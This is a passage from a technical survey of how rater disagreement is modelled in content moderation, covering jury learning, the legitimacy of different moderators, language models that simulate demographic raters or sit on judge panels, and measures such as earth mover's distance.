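Gordon and colleagues also studied what juries people would choose. They recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, and paid each $40 to complete a survey about a hypothetical platform. Each moderator read a sample of comments and then filled 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because the other two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", when in the system it meant people who had described themselves as "Other".

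The implicit jury, the average mix of people who had rated each comment in the dataset, was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, who filled about three quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may have encouraged this variety by listing seven options for race, of which the average jury included 5.7. A form that asked for percentages of a population might have produced different juries.

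The researchers then ran the moderators' juries on test comments. They dropped about 4% of the seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits. For people eligible for these juries, the average error was 1.05 with the standard classifier and 0.62 with jury learning. Replacing the standard classifier with a moderator's jury changed an average of 13.6% of decisions between toxic and non-toxic. The comments whose decisions changed tended to be more contested, with two raters of the same comment disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

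Jury learning clearly represented the chosen jurors better than the standard classifier did. The 13.6% of decisions that flipped are harder to attribute to the choice of jurors, because the two systems also differ in design. Some decisions might have flipped even with a jury that matched the dataset's make-up, and running jury learning with such a jury would have separated the two effects. A flipped decision is also an improvement only if the new jury has a better claim to decide.

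### Who should have a seat

That claim depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose preferences developers use to train chatbots. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to settle a question because they represent the public. The table gives Coyne's examples.

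| Question | Role of the raters | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would |
| Is its advice about a drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community |
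| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | A random, representative group |

**A representative sample** suits the last two questions because it can show what a community thinks or produce a decision that people have reason to accept. However, it gives small groups little influence. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have no member on nearly four out of five randomly drawn 12-person juries, and would rarely affect the result even when it had one.

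**The people affected** have a claim to seats on the jury, however few they are. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group should judge whether a statement harms them, because they bear the harm and are likely to know most about it. Coyne makes the related point that if raters are there to identify harms outsiders would miss, a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions. But members of a group often disagree with one another, so including them does not settle whether a statement is harmful. The person whose comment the team might remove is also affected. And in countries where a group faces persecution, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

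**Experts** have the best claim to a place on the jury when the judgement depends on knowledge, as with a drug dose or a coded insult. This expertise need not be professional. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew how the community used language made better-informed judgements than raters without that knowledge. Expertise is a weaker basis for deciding how much offence a community should tolerate, since people who understand a comment equally well can still disagree about that.

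**The existing majority** can be defended by appeal to majority rule, which Coyne notes is the default way to settle disagreements. Coyne adds that people have more reason to accept losing one vote if they have a chance of winning others. This argument fails for a group that loses every time. It also applies only to the majority of the community, which may not be the majority in the dataset.

Modelling raters individually does not help much if the developer then takes a majority vote of the same raters. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset of posts that raters had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Of all disagreement, 42.6% was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A classifier trained on majority labels was about 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. With a separate output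 for each rater, the gap grew to 28 points. Some gap is inevitable, because a small change in who rated a disputed post could have changed its majority label. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that researchers should change how they collect labels, since none of the fixes they tried after training worked.

Coyne classes jury learning as an example of the authority role, because Gordon and colleagues justify it by who the jurors are. But Coyne says raters get authority from being a random or representative group whose decisions the designers agree to respect. A jury that a developer picks by hand may be neither random nor representative, and a developer who adjusts the seats until the verdicts look right is not respecting the jury's decisions. Such a jury extends the developer's own judgement rather than having authority of its own.

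A company could remove a comment and tell its author that a jury had decided, even though the company chose the seats, the threshold and the combining rule, and the jurors never saw the comment. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which designers appear to hand over decisions they still control. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the risk and hold that the organisation using the classifier remains accountable for what it does. That seems especially right for modelled juries, because jurors who never gave an opinion on the comment can't defend the verdict.

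### Which decision-makers people accept

Surveys can show whose decisions people will accept, though they can't settle who ought to decide. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four contested posts, each with a decision to keep or remove it. The researchers chose the decisions at random and attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, which gave a score with a 20-point range.

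Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best. Juries and algorithms scored about the same. In their comments, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody would vet the jurors properly. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between participants who strongly disagreed and those who strongly agreed.

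*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 3,000 Americans rated hypothetical groups that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. The survey removed the effect of agreement by asking respondents to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. The table shows some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

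| Decision-maker | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, no discussion | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, no discussion | 4.1 |
| Three politically balanced laypeople, no discussion | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool, no discussion | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform, no discussion | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty laypeople from a nationally representative pool, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.2 |

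The last row shows that a lay jury can match experts if it is well designed. Increasing the jury from three people to 30 helped, but increasing it further to 3,000 did not. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped, as did letting them talk to each other. Democrats shared the general preference for experts, rating the best expert panels above the best lay juries, but Republicans did the opposite.

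Both surveys described juries of real people, so their results don't transfer directly to modelled ones. A developer could give a modelled jury 30 seats and a representative make-up, and restrict it to raters who had passed a test, but the jurors could not hold a discussion. People might also regard a modelled jury as just another algorithm, which would put it near the bottom of the table. The question about misleading content may also favour experts, because it is more factual than a question about offensiveness.

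### Votes without discussion

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their juries do not deliberate. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested what discussion contributes. To check whether the same online jury would judge similar cases the same way, they changed the names that members saw for one another, so that people who had already deliberated together did not realise it when they met again. According to an account on the legal news site JD Supra, groups were consistent only when they deliberated.

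A trained model gives the same prediction every time for the same juror and comment, so a modelled jury's verdicts vary only with the draw of jurors, and taking the median keeps that variation small. Consistency is therefore a weak reason to prefer real juries. A stronger reason is that real jurors can explain things to each other, which modelled jurors can't. If only Rater E recognised the coded insult in comment 2, a few words of explanation might have changed the other four ratings. A modelled jury of the same five people can only combine predictions of what each would have said alone.

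Discussion can also make groups more extreme, and Martel and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it improves a group's judgements as mixed. A moderation team could use modelled juries for routine comments and send disputed ones to a panel of real people. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest human review when the model predicts that raters will disagree widely or that the group targeted by a comment will disagree with the majority. Such a system would still miss disputed comments on which the model wrongly predicts that everyone agrees.

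### Other ways to combine the votes

The verdict depends on how the jurors' predicted ratings are combined, as well as on how the seats are allocated. The table applies four rules for combining them to the jury with nine seats for group A and three for group B, assuming a predicted rating of 0.6 for every member of A and 1.8 for every member of B.

| Rule | Result | Verdict with a threshold of 1 |
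|---|---|---|
| Average the seats | 0.9 | Not toxic |
| Take a majority vote of the seats | 3 of 12 votes for "toxic" | Not toxic |
| Minimise the largest gap between the score and any group's rating | 1.2 | Toxic |
| Give each group its own answer | 0.6 for A, 1.8 for B | Depends on the reader |

Under majority vote, group B would need seven seats to change the verdict, so four seats would have to change hands instead of two.

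The third rule protects the worst-off group. A score of 1.2 is 0.6 points from each group's rating, and any other score would be further from one of them. The number of seats makes no difference, so a large group can't outvote a small one. However, the result depends entirely on the groups with the most extreme ratings, and those ratings may be extreme only because the model has little data on those groups. If the model had overestimated group B's rating by 0.6 points, the score would be 0.3 too high under this rule but only 0.15 too high under the average. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that applies a similar idea to training by giving priority to the groups that the model has served worst so far.

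The last rule does not produce a single verdict. *Learning from Personal Preferences* (Jiang, Ustun and Hullman) proposes training several models, each specialised for a different segment of the population, and measuring the system's performance across users instead of against one majority label. This suits decisions that can differ between readers, such as which comments to hide in a person's own feed, but not decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether to delete a comment.

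## Language models asked to judge as a person or group

The jurors in jury learning come from a dataset of past ratings. A developer who has no such dataset can create a simulated rater by describing a person or group in a language model's prompt. This takes little or no training and can cover people who never rated anything, but the developer then has no ratings from them to check the answers against.

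### What to put in the prompt

A prompt can describe a rater in three main ways.

| Description | Example | What the developer must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | "You are 35 to 39 years old" | A few survey answers |
| Value profile, a written summary of what the rater cares about | "High tolerance for offensive language" | Past ratings to infer it from, or an interview |
| Past ratings | Ten comments, each with the rating this person gave it | The ratings themselves |

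Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of description in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They prompted one language model to write a value profile from some of a rater's past ratings. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted how that rater had judged other items. The researchers fine-tuned the second model separately for each kind of description, so their results show how much useful information a description contains, not how well an off-the-shelf chatbot would use it.

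They measured this information as

I = H(no description) − H(description)

where H is the average cross-entropy of the predictions, so I is larger when the description makes the predictions better. All the test raters were people whose ratings the second model had not seen in training.

The comparison relies mainly on four large datasets, which cover US opinion polls, toxic comments, chatbot safety (the DICES data) and moral judgements. In the last, the "raters" are about 4,500 written values, rights and duties, so only the first three describe real people. Past ratings helped most on all four. Profiles written by the strongest model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings. Demographics added little, except on the opinion polls, where political affiliation was a strong predictor and value profiles had no advantage.

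Past ratings therefore help with new raters, whereas neither demographics nor identifying numbers helped Orlikowski and colleagues' models with them. But the developer first has to collect some ratings from each new person.

Some of the information in a profile may just reflect how strict the rater is. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups that each shared one profile. On DICES, using two groups kept 60% of the information in the past ratings. One group's profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other's a strong reaction to negativity. With four groups, each had a similar mix of demographics. Raters of toxic comments were harder to sort into a few types, and their profiles mentioned more specific matters, such as profanity and stereotyping.

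One advantage of a value profile is that the person it describes can read it and object. The profile is still a guess, because different values can lead to the same ratings. As a check, Sorensen and colleagues gave a Gemini model two profiles and two sets of predictions to match. It matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that the predictions follow the wording of the profile, but not that the profile describes the person accurately.

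### Whose judgements models match without a profile

Demographic prompting is the cheapest of the three methods because it needs no ratings from the people it describes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested it on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twenty-two of them formed eleven pairs, each with a base model, which only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. The remaining model was instruction-tuned.

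The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, all on five-point scales. The human ratings came from the collection Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. After removing small demographic categories, Occhipinti and colleagues had 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

They used the probabilities each model gave to the five answer letters, rather than a single answer, as a predicted distribution, and compared it with the distribution of a group's real ratings. Their score, s, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale. It is based on earth mover's distance, which measures how far along the scale probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A fall of 0.01 in s is equivalent to moving 4% of the probability one point in the wrong direction.

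Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. They matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. They matched men and women about equally well.

Part of the racial gap comes from the data, because a group with several ratings per item has a smoother distribution that is easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one random rating per group for each item, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters best. The closer match with college-educated raters is less consistent. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models best matched people with a high-school education or less.

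### What a demographic profile changes

Occhipinti and colleagues then added profiles with one or two attributes, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". They measured the effect as

Δs = s(with profile) − s(without profile)

with both scores calculated against the ratings of the group in the profile. A negative Δs means that the model matched the group better before the prompt mentioned it.

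Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect for instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but profiles moved these models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and further from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

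The largest loss was for Black raters, with a Δs of −0.033 across the three tasks. On offensiveness, their Δs was −0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point in the wrong direction, and for Black women it was −0.087. On intimacy, the Δs for Black raters was −0.018. No minority profile caused a loss on politeness.

These losses don't seem to depend on the prompt's wording. A second version of the prompt used an interview format, in which the model's answers stated the profile in the first person. With this version, the profile's effect on instruction-tuned models was negative for all 16 demographic groups, so the loss for Black raters persisted while the gains for White and college-educated raters disappeared. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016).

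Base models would be a poor choice of simulated rater, even though profiles improved their scores. Without a profile, they scored 0.077 below instruction-tuned models, a gap far larger than their gain from profiles.

### Perspective or stereotype

If a profile gave a model the group's perspective, it would shift the model's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from other people's. The table compares the measured shift with the group's actual difference for instruction-tuned models, with the five-point scale rescaled to 0 to 1.

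| Task | Profile | Group's real difference from the average of all raters | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Intimacy | Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |

On offensiveness, the profile for Black raters exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the profile for women created a difference where almost none existed. On politeness, the profile for Asian raters raised the models' ratings, although Asian raters actually gave lower ratings than average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers an expectation about the group, such as that its members take offence easily, instead of reproducing how those members judge.

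The match with Black raters probably got worse because the models already rated comments as too offensive without a profile, and the profile raised those ratings further. Exaggeration alone can't explain the change, because if the models had started at the average of all raters, the profile would have moved their ratings from 0.052 too low for Black raters to 0.028 too high, a smaller error. Consistent with this explanation, the study also found that the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (a correlation of −0.93).

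The opposite happened with politeness. Models rated emails at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people, and profiles that raised the ratings improved the match. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. Adding a constant to every politeness rating might have worked just as well.

The evidence for stereotyping is strongest for women on offensiveness, because there was hardly any real difference to exaggerate. It is weaker for small groups, because each text had only about six ratings and many had just one from a Black or Asian rater. Still, when the researchers resampled the raters and the models, the overall loss for Black raters stayed between −0.048 and −0.020. The study did not include the largest commercial models, and it used each model's first answer without letting it reason. A stronger model might predict each group's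 ratings more accurately, although larger models did no better within the range tested.

### Estimating the share of a group that would object

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) got a much more favourable result when they asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than telling it to answer as a woman.

One study used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had given their own view of whether each comment was toxic. Language models and separate groups of people then estimated, without seeing any of these ratings, what share of each gender group had called each comment toxic. Three GPT models each made smaller errors than a single person did, even when that person belonged to the group in question.

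The models' estimates also compared well with people's direct ratings. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is possible because a few people are a very small sample of a divided group.

### Bias, correlation and variance

Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

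error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average. V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Collecting more estimates reduces only the part of the variance that they don't share, so the bias and the shared variance remain.

Suppose that 30% of a group would call a comment toxic. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the rating of a randomly chosen member has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Randomly chosen members are an unbiased sample of the group and their errors are independent, so the average of k ratings has an expected squared error of 0.21 / k. Now suppose that a model's estimates are 0.2 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

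| Estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Four raters | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| Five raters | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| One model estimate | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |

The model is more accurate than four raters and slightly less accurate than five, even though it typically estimates 50% when the truth is 30%. Four raters do worse because their estimate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it is often far from 30%.

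The comparison depends on the comment and the budget. If only 5% of the group objected, one rating would have a variance of 0.0475, so a model with the same error as before would be slightly more accurate than one rater but less accurate than the average of two. Running the model repeatedly would not help much, because its error can't fall below the squared bias of 0.04. For the original comment, the average of six raters already has a lower error, 0.035.

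Bias also does more harm when a developer averages over many comments. With 1,000 comments like this one and a single human rating for each, the estimated average share would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the model's bias were the same on every comment, its average would still be 20 points too high. Using one model estimate per comment can therefore be a bad way to measure how toxic a whole website is, even if the model is a good replacement for a handful of raters on a single comment.

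The formula also helps explain why people are poor at guessing a group's view. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic, and did worse when they did not belong to the group, especially when women estimated men's judgements. Amin and colleagues suggest that such people know an unrepresentative set of group members and also project their own standards onto them. If each mistake lowers the estimate by 0.1, together they lower it by 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.04, twice the 0.02 obtained by squaring each bias separately and adding the results. Amin and colleagues expect a model's errors to reinforce each other less, because gaps in its training data and distortions from its later training have different causes, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

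They compared base models with versions that had further training. For Gemma 3 12B, this training reduced the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but increased the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. The bias figures are averages over all comments, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Further training therefore makes a model's estimates more repeatable, which can make them look more reliable than they are.

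### Where people do better

A model can estimate a group's judgements well from how toxic a comment seems to people in general, without using any information specific to the group. To test for this, Amin and colleagues compared the real difference between two groups' shares for each comment with the difference between the model's two estimates.

For differences between men and non-binary people, estimates by people from those groups had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences. Several models did significantly worse, including DeepSeek-R1 32B (0.05) and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning (0.08). Only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning did about as well as people. For differences between women and men, the best models did not perform significantly differently from people. Women and non-binary people agreed so closely that there was little difference to detect.

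Even 0.31 is a weak correlation. Some of the weakness must come from noise in the target, because a share based on 15 non-binary raters can easily be 10 points off. But that noise affected people and models alike, so it doesn't explain why people did better.

Models also did worse on some narrower groups. On DICES, the errors of all 16 models increased as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. The narrower groups have fewer raters, so noisier targets may account for some of this increase. Errors did not follow the same pattern when the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to those men with no more than a high-school education, and several models became more accurate. Amin and colleagues expect people to keep their advantage when a group is small and cohesive, or rare enough that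 a model's training data contains little about it. They add that the people affected should take part in some decisions, however accurate the estimate.

Reasoning before answering often made the models' estimates worse. The researchers read some of this reasoning and found what they call criterion drift, in which a model shifts from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, compared with the actual figure of 89%.

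This drift lowered the estimates in the cases they examined, so whether it improved accuracy depended on where a model started. Non-binary raters called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, so reasoning improved its accuracy. Qwen3 32B started at 61%, already slightly too low, and reasoning made its estimate less accurate.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Adding definitions of toxicity generally made two open-weight GPT models more accurate by reducing their bias, but adding three example comments with the correct percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate. A developer therefore needs some real ratings from the group to find out which prompt works, even if the aim is to avoid collecting them.

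### Why the two results can both hold

Occhipinti and colleagues compared a model that had a profile with the same model without one, while Amin and colleagues compared models with people, so both results can be true. A model could still beat three raters even if a group's name made its estimate slightly worse, because three raters are such a small sample.

The two studies also have different targets. On a five-point scale, a model can estimate a group's average correctly and still get its distribution wrong. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, which four men and four women rated. Both groups had an average of 0.375 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the men's ratings were all near the middle, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. An estimate of 0.375 would have matched both averages but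 hidden this difference. Amin and colleagues have an easier target because they reduced their toxicity ratings to toxic or not toxic, and with only two options the share of raters who chose "toxic" gives the whole distribution.

The form of the question probably also contributes. When told "You are a woman", the model is prompted to give one answer in character, so the probabilities it assigns to the five letters reflect its uncertainty about that answer as much as any disagreement among women. A question beginning "What percentage of women" prompts it to estimate the spread of women's answers directly. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which found that language models describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it through role-play.

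Amin and colleagues also tested more capable models, and their main comparison with people was by gender, whereas the largest losses in the other study involved race. When they did look at race, on DICES, one of their main models had a higher error for Black raters than for White raters. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same models the same items with both kinds of prompt and score the answers in both ways. Until someone does this, a developer who needs a large group's average and can collect only a few ratings has reason to ask a model for a percentage. There is much less reason to use demographic profiles as jurors.

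### Panels of several language models

A developer can also combine the judgements of several language models, which may cancel out some of their individual errors. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced one large model, GPT-4, with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three sets of factual questions, the panel's judgements of whether an answer was correct agreed with people's more closely than GPT-4's did, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.63 to 0.84. The panel cost about one-eighth to one-seventh as much as GPT-4.

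Part of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on one of the sets from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76. The panel also reduced models' tendency to favour their own family. When GPT-4 ranked chatbots, it placed another version of GPT-4 second, while users' votes put that version fourth.

Despite the title, such a panel differs from the juries of Gordon and colleagues because its seats go to models rather than groups of people. If a developer gives one vote each to three companies' models, each company's training choices account for a third of the vote. The panel can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but the verdict will still omit any view that all three models lack.

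The benefit also depends on the models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

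n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. On one dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. This is the variance part of Amin and colleagues' formula in another form, with φ in place of γ.

| Dataset | Independent votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single model |
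|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the models' errors on MNLI had been independent, the panel's accuracy would have been about 94%, and we would expect all nine models to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51. Weighting the models by accuracy or using Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap. The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, since a developer would not know in advance which model would be most accurate. Some of the "errors" are also minority opinions that many people shared, but nine models that all choose the same minority answer still provide much less than nine separate opinions.

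Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel and a target better suited to subjective judgements, the share of people who chose each label. They compared this with the share of models that chose each label, and calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same error. On the three sentence-pair datasets, 32 models matched 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels. Doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.1 of a label. On 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models matched only about 1.5 labels.

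So 32 models did worse on toxicity than the single model in Amin and colleagues' study, which did as well as three to five raters. The two studies used different comments and models, but the kind of answer they asked for probably matters more. Li and colleagues made each model choose one label. If 60% of people find a comment toxic and every model picks the more likely answer, 100% of the panel labels it toxic. A single model's estimate of the percentage can at least reflect that people are divided.

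Choosing panel members for their differences helps a little. Li and colleagues built panels of five and seven from the most accurate models, then replaced one or two with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all eight tests and brought the panel's votes closer to people's. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller. Amin and colleagues also found modest gains from averaging models from different families, but the average was often less accurate than the best single model.

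Giving one model several personas is cheaper than running several models, but it may not produce independent raters either. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, prompted Llama 2 13B with personas based on the raters of two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, the six human raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, while the six personas had 0.58 to 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. On abusive messages to chatbots, seven of the eight human raters most resembled the same persona, and six of the eight personas matched no human rater. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may vary more between personas. But a profile can also add disagreement that people don't have, as happened when Occhipinti and colleagues had models judge offensiveness as women.

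## Measuring accuracy when raters disagree

A developer can compare a model's predictions with the distribution of ratings that an item received, which is its soft label, or with the rating that each person gave. A model can do well on one of these targets and badly on the other, as comment 3 from the invented table illustrates.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Average error per person |
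|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | |
| First model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Second model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The first model predicts the right set of ratings but assigns them to the wrong people, so its distribution is perfect but its individual predictions are poor. The second model predicts the median rating for everyone. Its error per person is half that of the first model, but it predicts no disagreement.

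Individual ratings need to be accurate when a jury's seats go to particular people, but a team that only wants to know how many readers would object to a comment needs the distribution of ratings.

### Distances between distributions

Let hₖ be the share of raters who chose option k and pₖ the share that the model predicted. Cross-entropy is

−Σ hₖ log pₖ

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the real shares, but this minimum is 0 only if all raters agree. With natural logarithms, a perfect prediction for an evenly split yes-or-no item scores 0.69. A prediction of 60% yes for an item on which everyone said yes scores 0.51, which looks better although the prediction is worse. Subtracting each item's minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for any perfect match. Both measures become infinite if the model gives no probability to an option that somebody chose.

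Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the shares:

Σ |pₖ − hₖ|

It runs from 0 to 2 and is easy to interpret, but like cross-entropy it takes no account of the order of the options. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, does. On a scale with K points it is

Σ |Pₖ − Hₖ|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where Pₖ and Hₖ are cumulative shares, meaning the predicted and real shares at point k or below. The result is the average number of points that each rating would have to move.

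Suppose every rater gave a comment a 0 on the scale from 0 to 4, and two models each assign a probability of 60% to that rating.

| Where the other 40% went | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Earth mover's distance suits ordered scales because, unlike Manhattan distance and cross-entropy, it gives a smaller error when the prediction is closer on the scale to the raters' answers. It assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size, as taking the mean rating does. For categories with no order, Manhattan distance or cross-entropy is better.

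### Two groups with the same mean

The table shows how to calculate the earth mover's distance between the men's and women's ratings of Occhipinti and colleagues' example, the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies.

| Rating | Men | Women | Men, cumulative share | Women, cumulative share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive at all | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second point | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
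| Third point | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth point | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Very offensive | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both means are 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gaps add up to an earth mover's distance of 1.0. Occhipinti and colleagues convert this to a similarity by dividing it by 4, the largest possible distance, and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.75. When they told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, its predictions had a similarity of only 0.67 to the women's ratings, so the men's ratings would have been a better prediction.

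The example explains the measure well, but it is not evidence that men and women judged this comment differently. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight ratings into two groups of four, 46 give a distance of 1.0 or more.

### Errors for individuals and groups

For labels, per-rater error is usually the share of predictions that are wrong. For ordered scales, it is the mean absolute error, the average of |yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ|. Researchers often divide this error by the range of the scale to compare datasets.

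An average over all raters can hide people whom the model predicts badly. Worst-group error addresses this by calculating the average error E_g within each group g and reporting the largest:

max E_g, over all groups g

In the jury learning test, the worst-group error by race is the error for Black raters. This measure needs reasonably large groups, because the largest of several noisy averages is likely to be an overestimate.

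The raters whom models predict worst may not belong to any one demographic group. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured how often each rater disagreed with others on the same items. For each extra standard deviation of disagreement, the models' squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale, or about 0.4 squared points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of the raters who disagreed often were probably careless, but if others were sincere, a worst-group score based on race or gender would not reveal how badly models predict them. Developers could also report errors separately for raters who often disagree.

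### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions to predict how people's judgements vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for some or all of four datasets.

| Dataset | Question | Answers | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this response? | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
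| MultiPICo | Is this reply ironic? | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Par | Are these two questions paraphrases? | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Entailment, neutral or contradiction, with more than one allowed | 500 | 4 |

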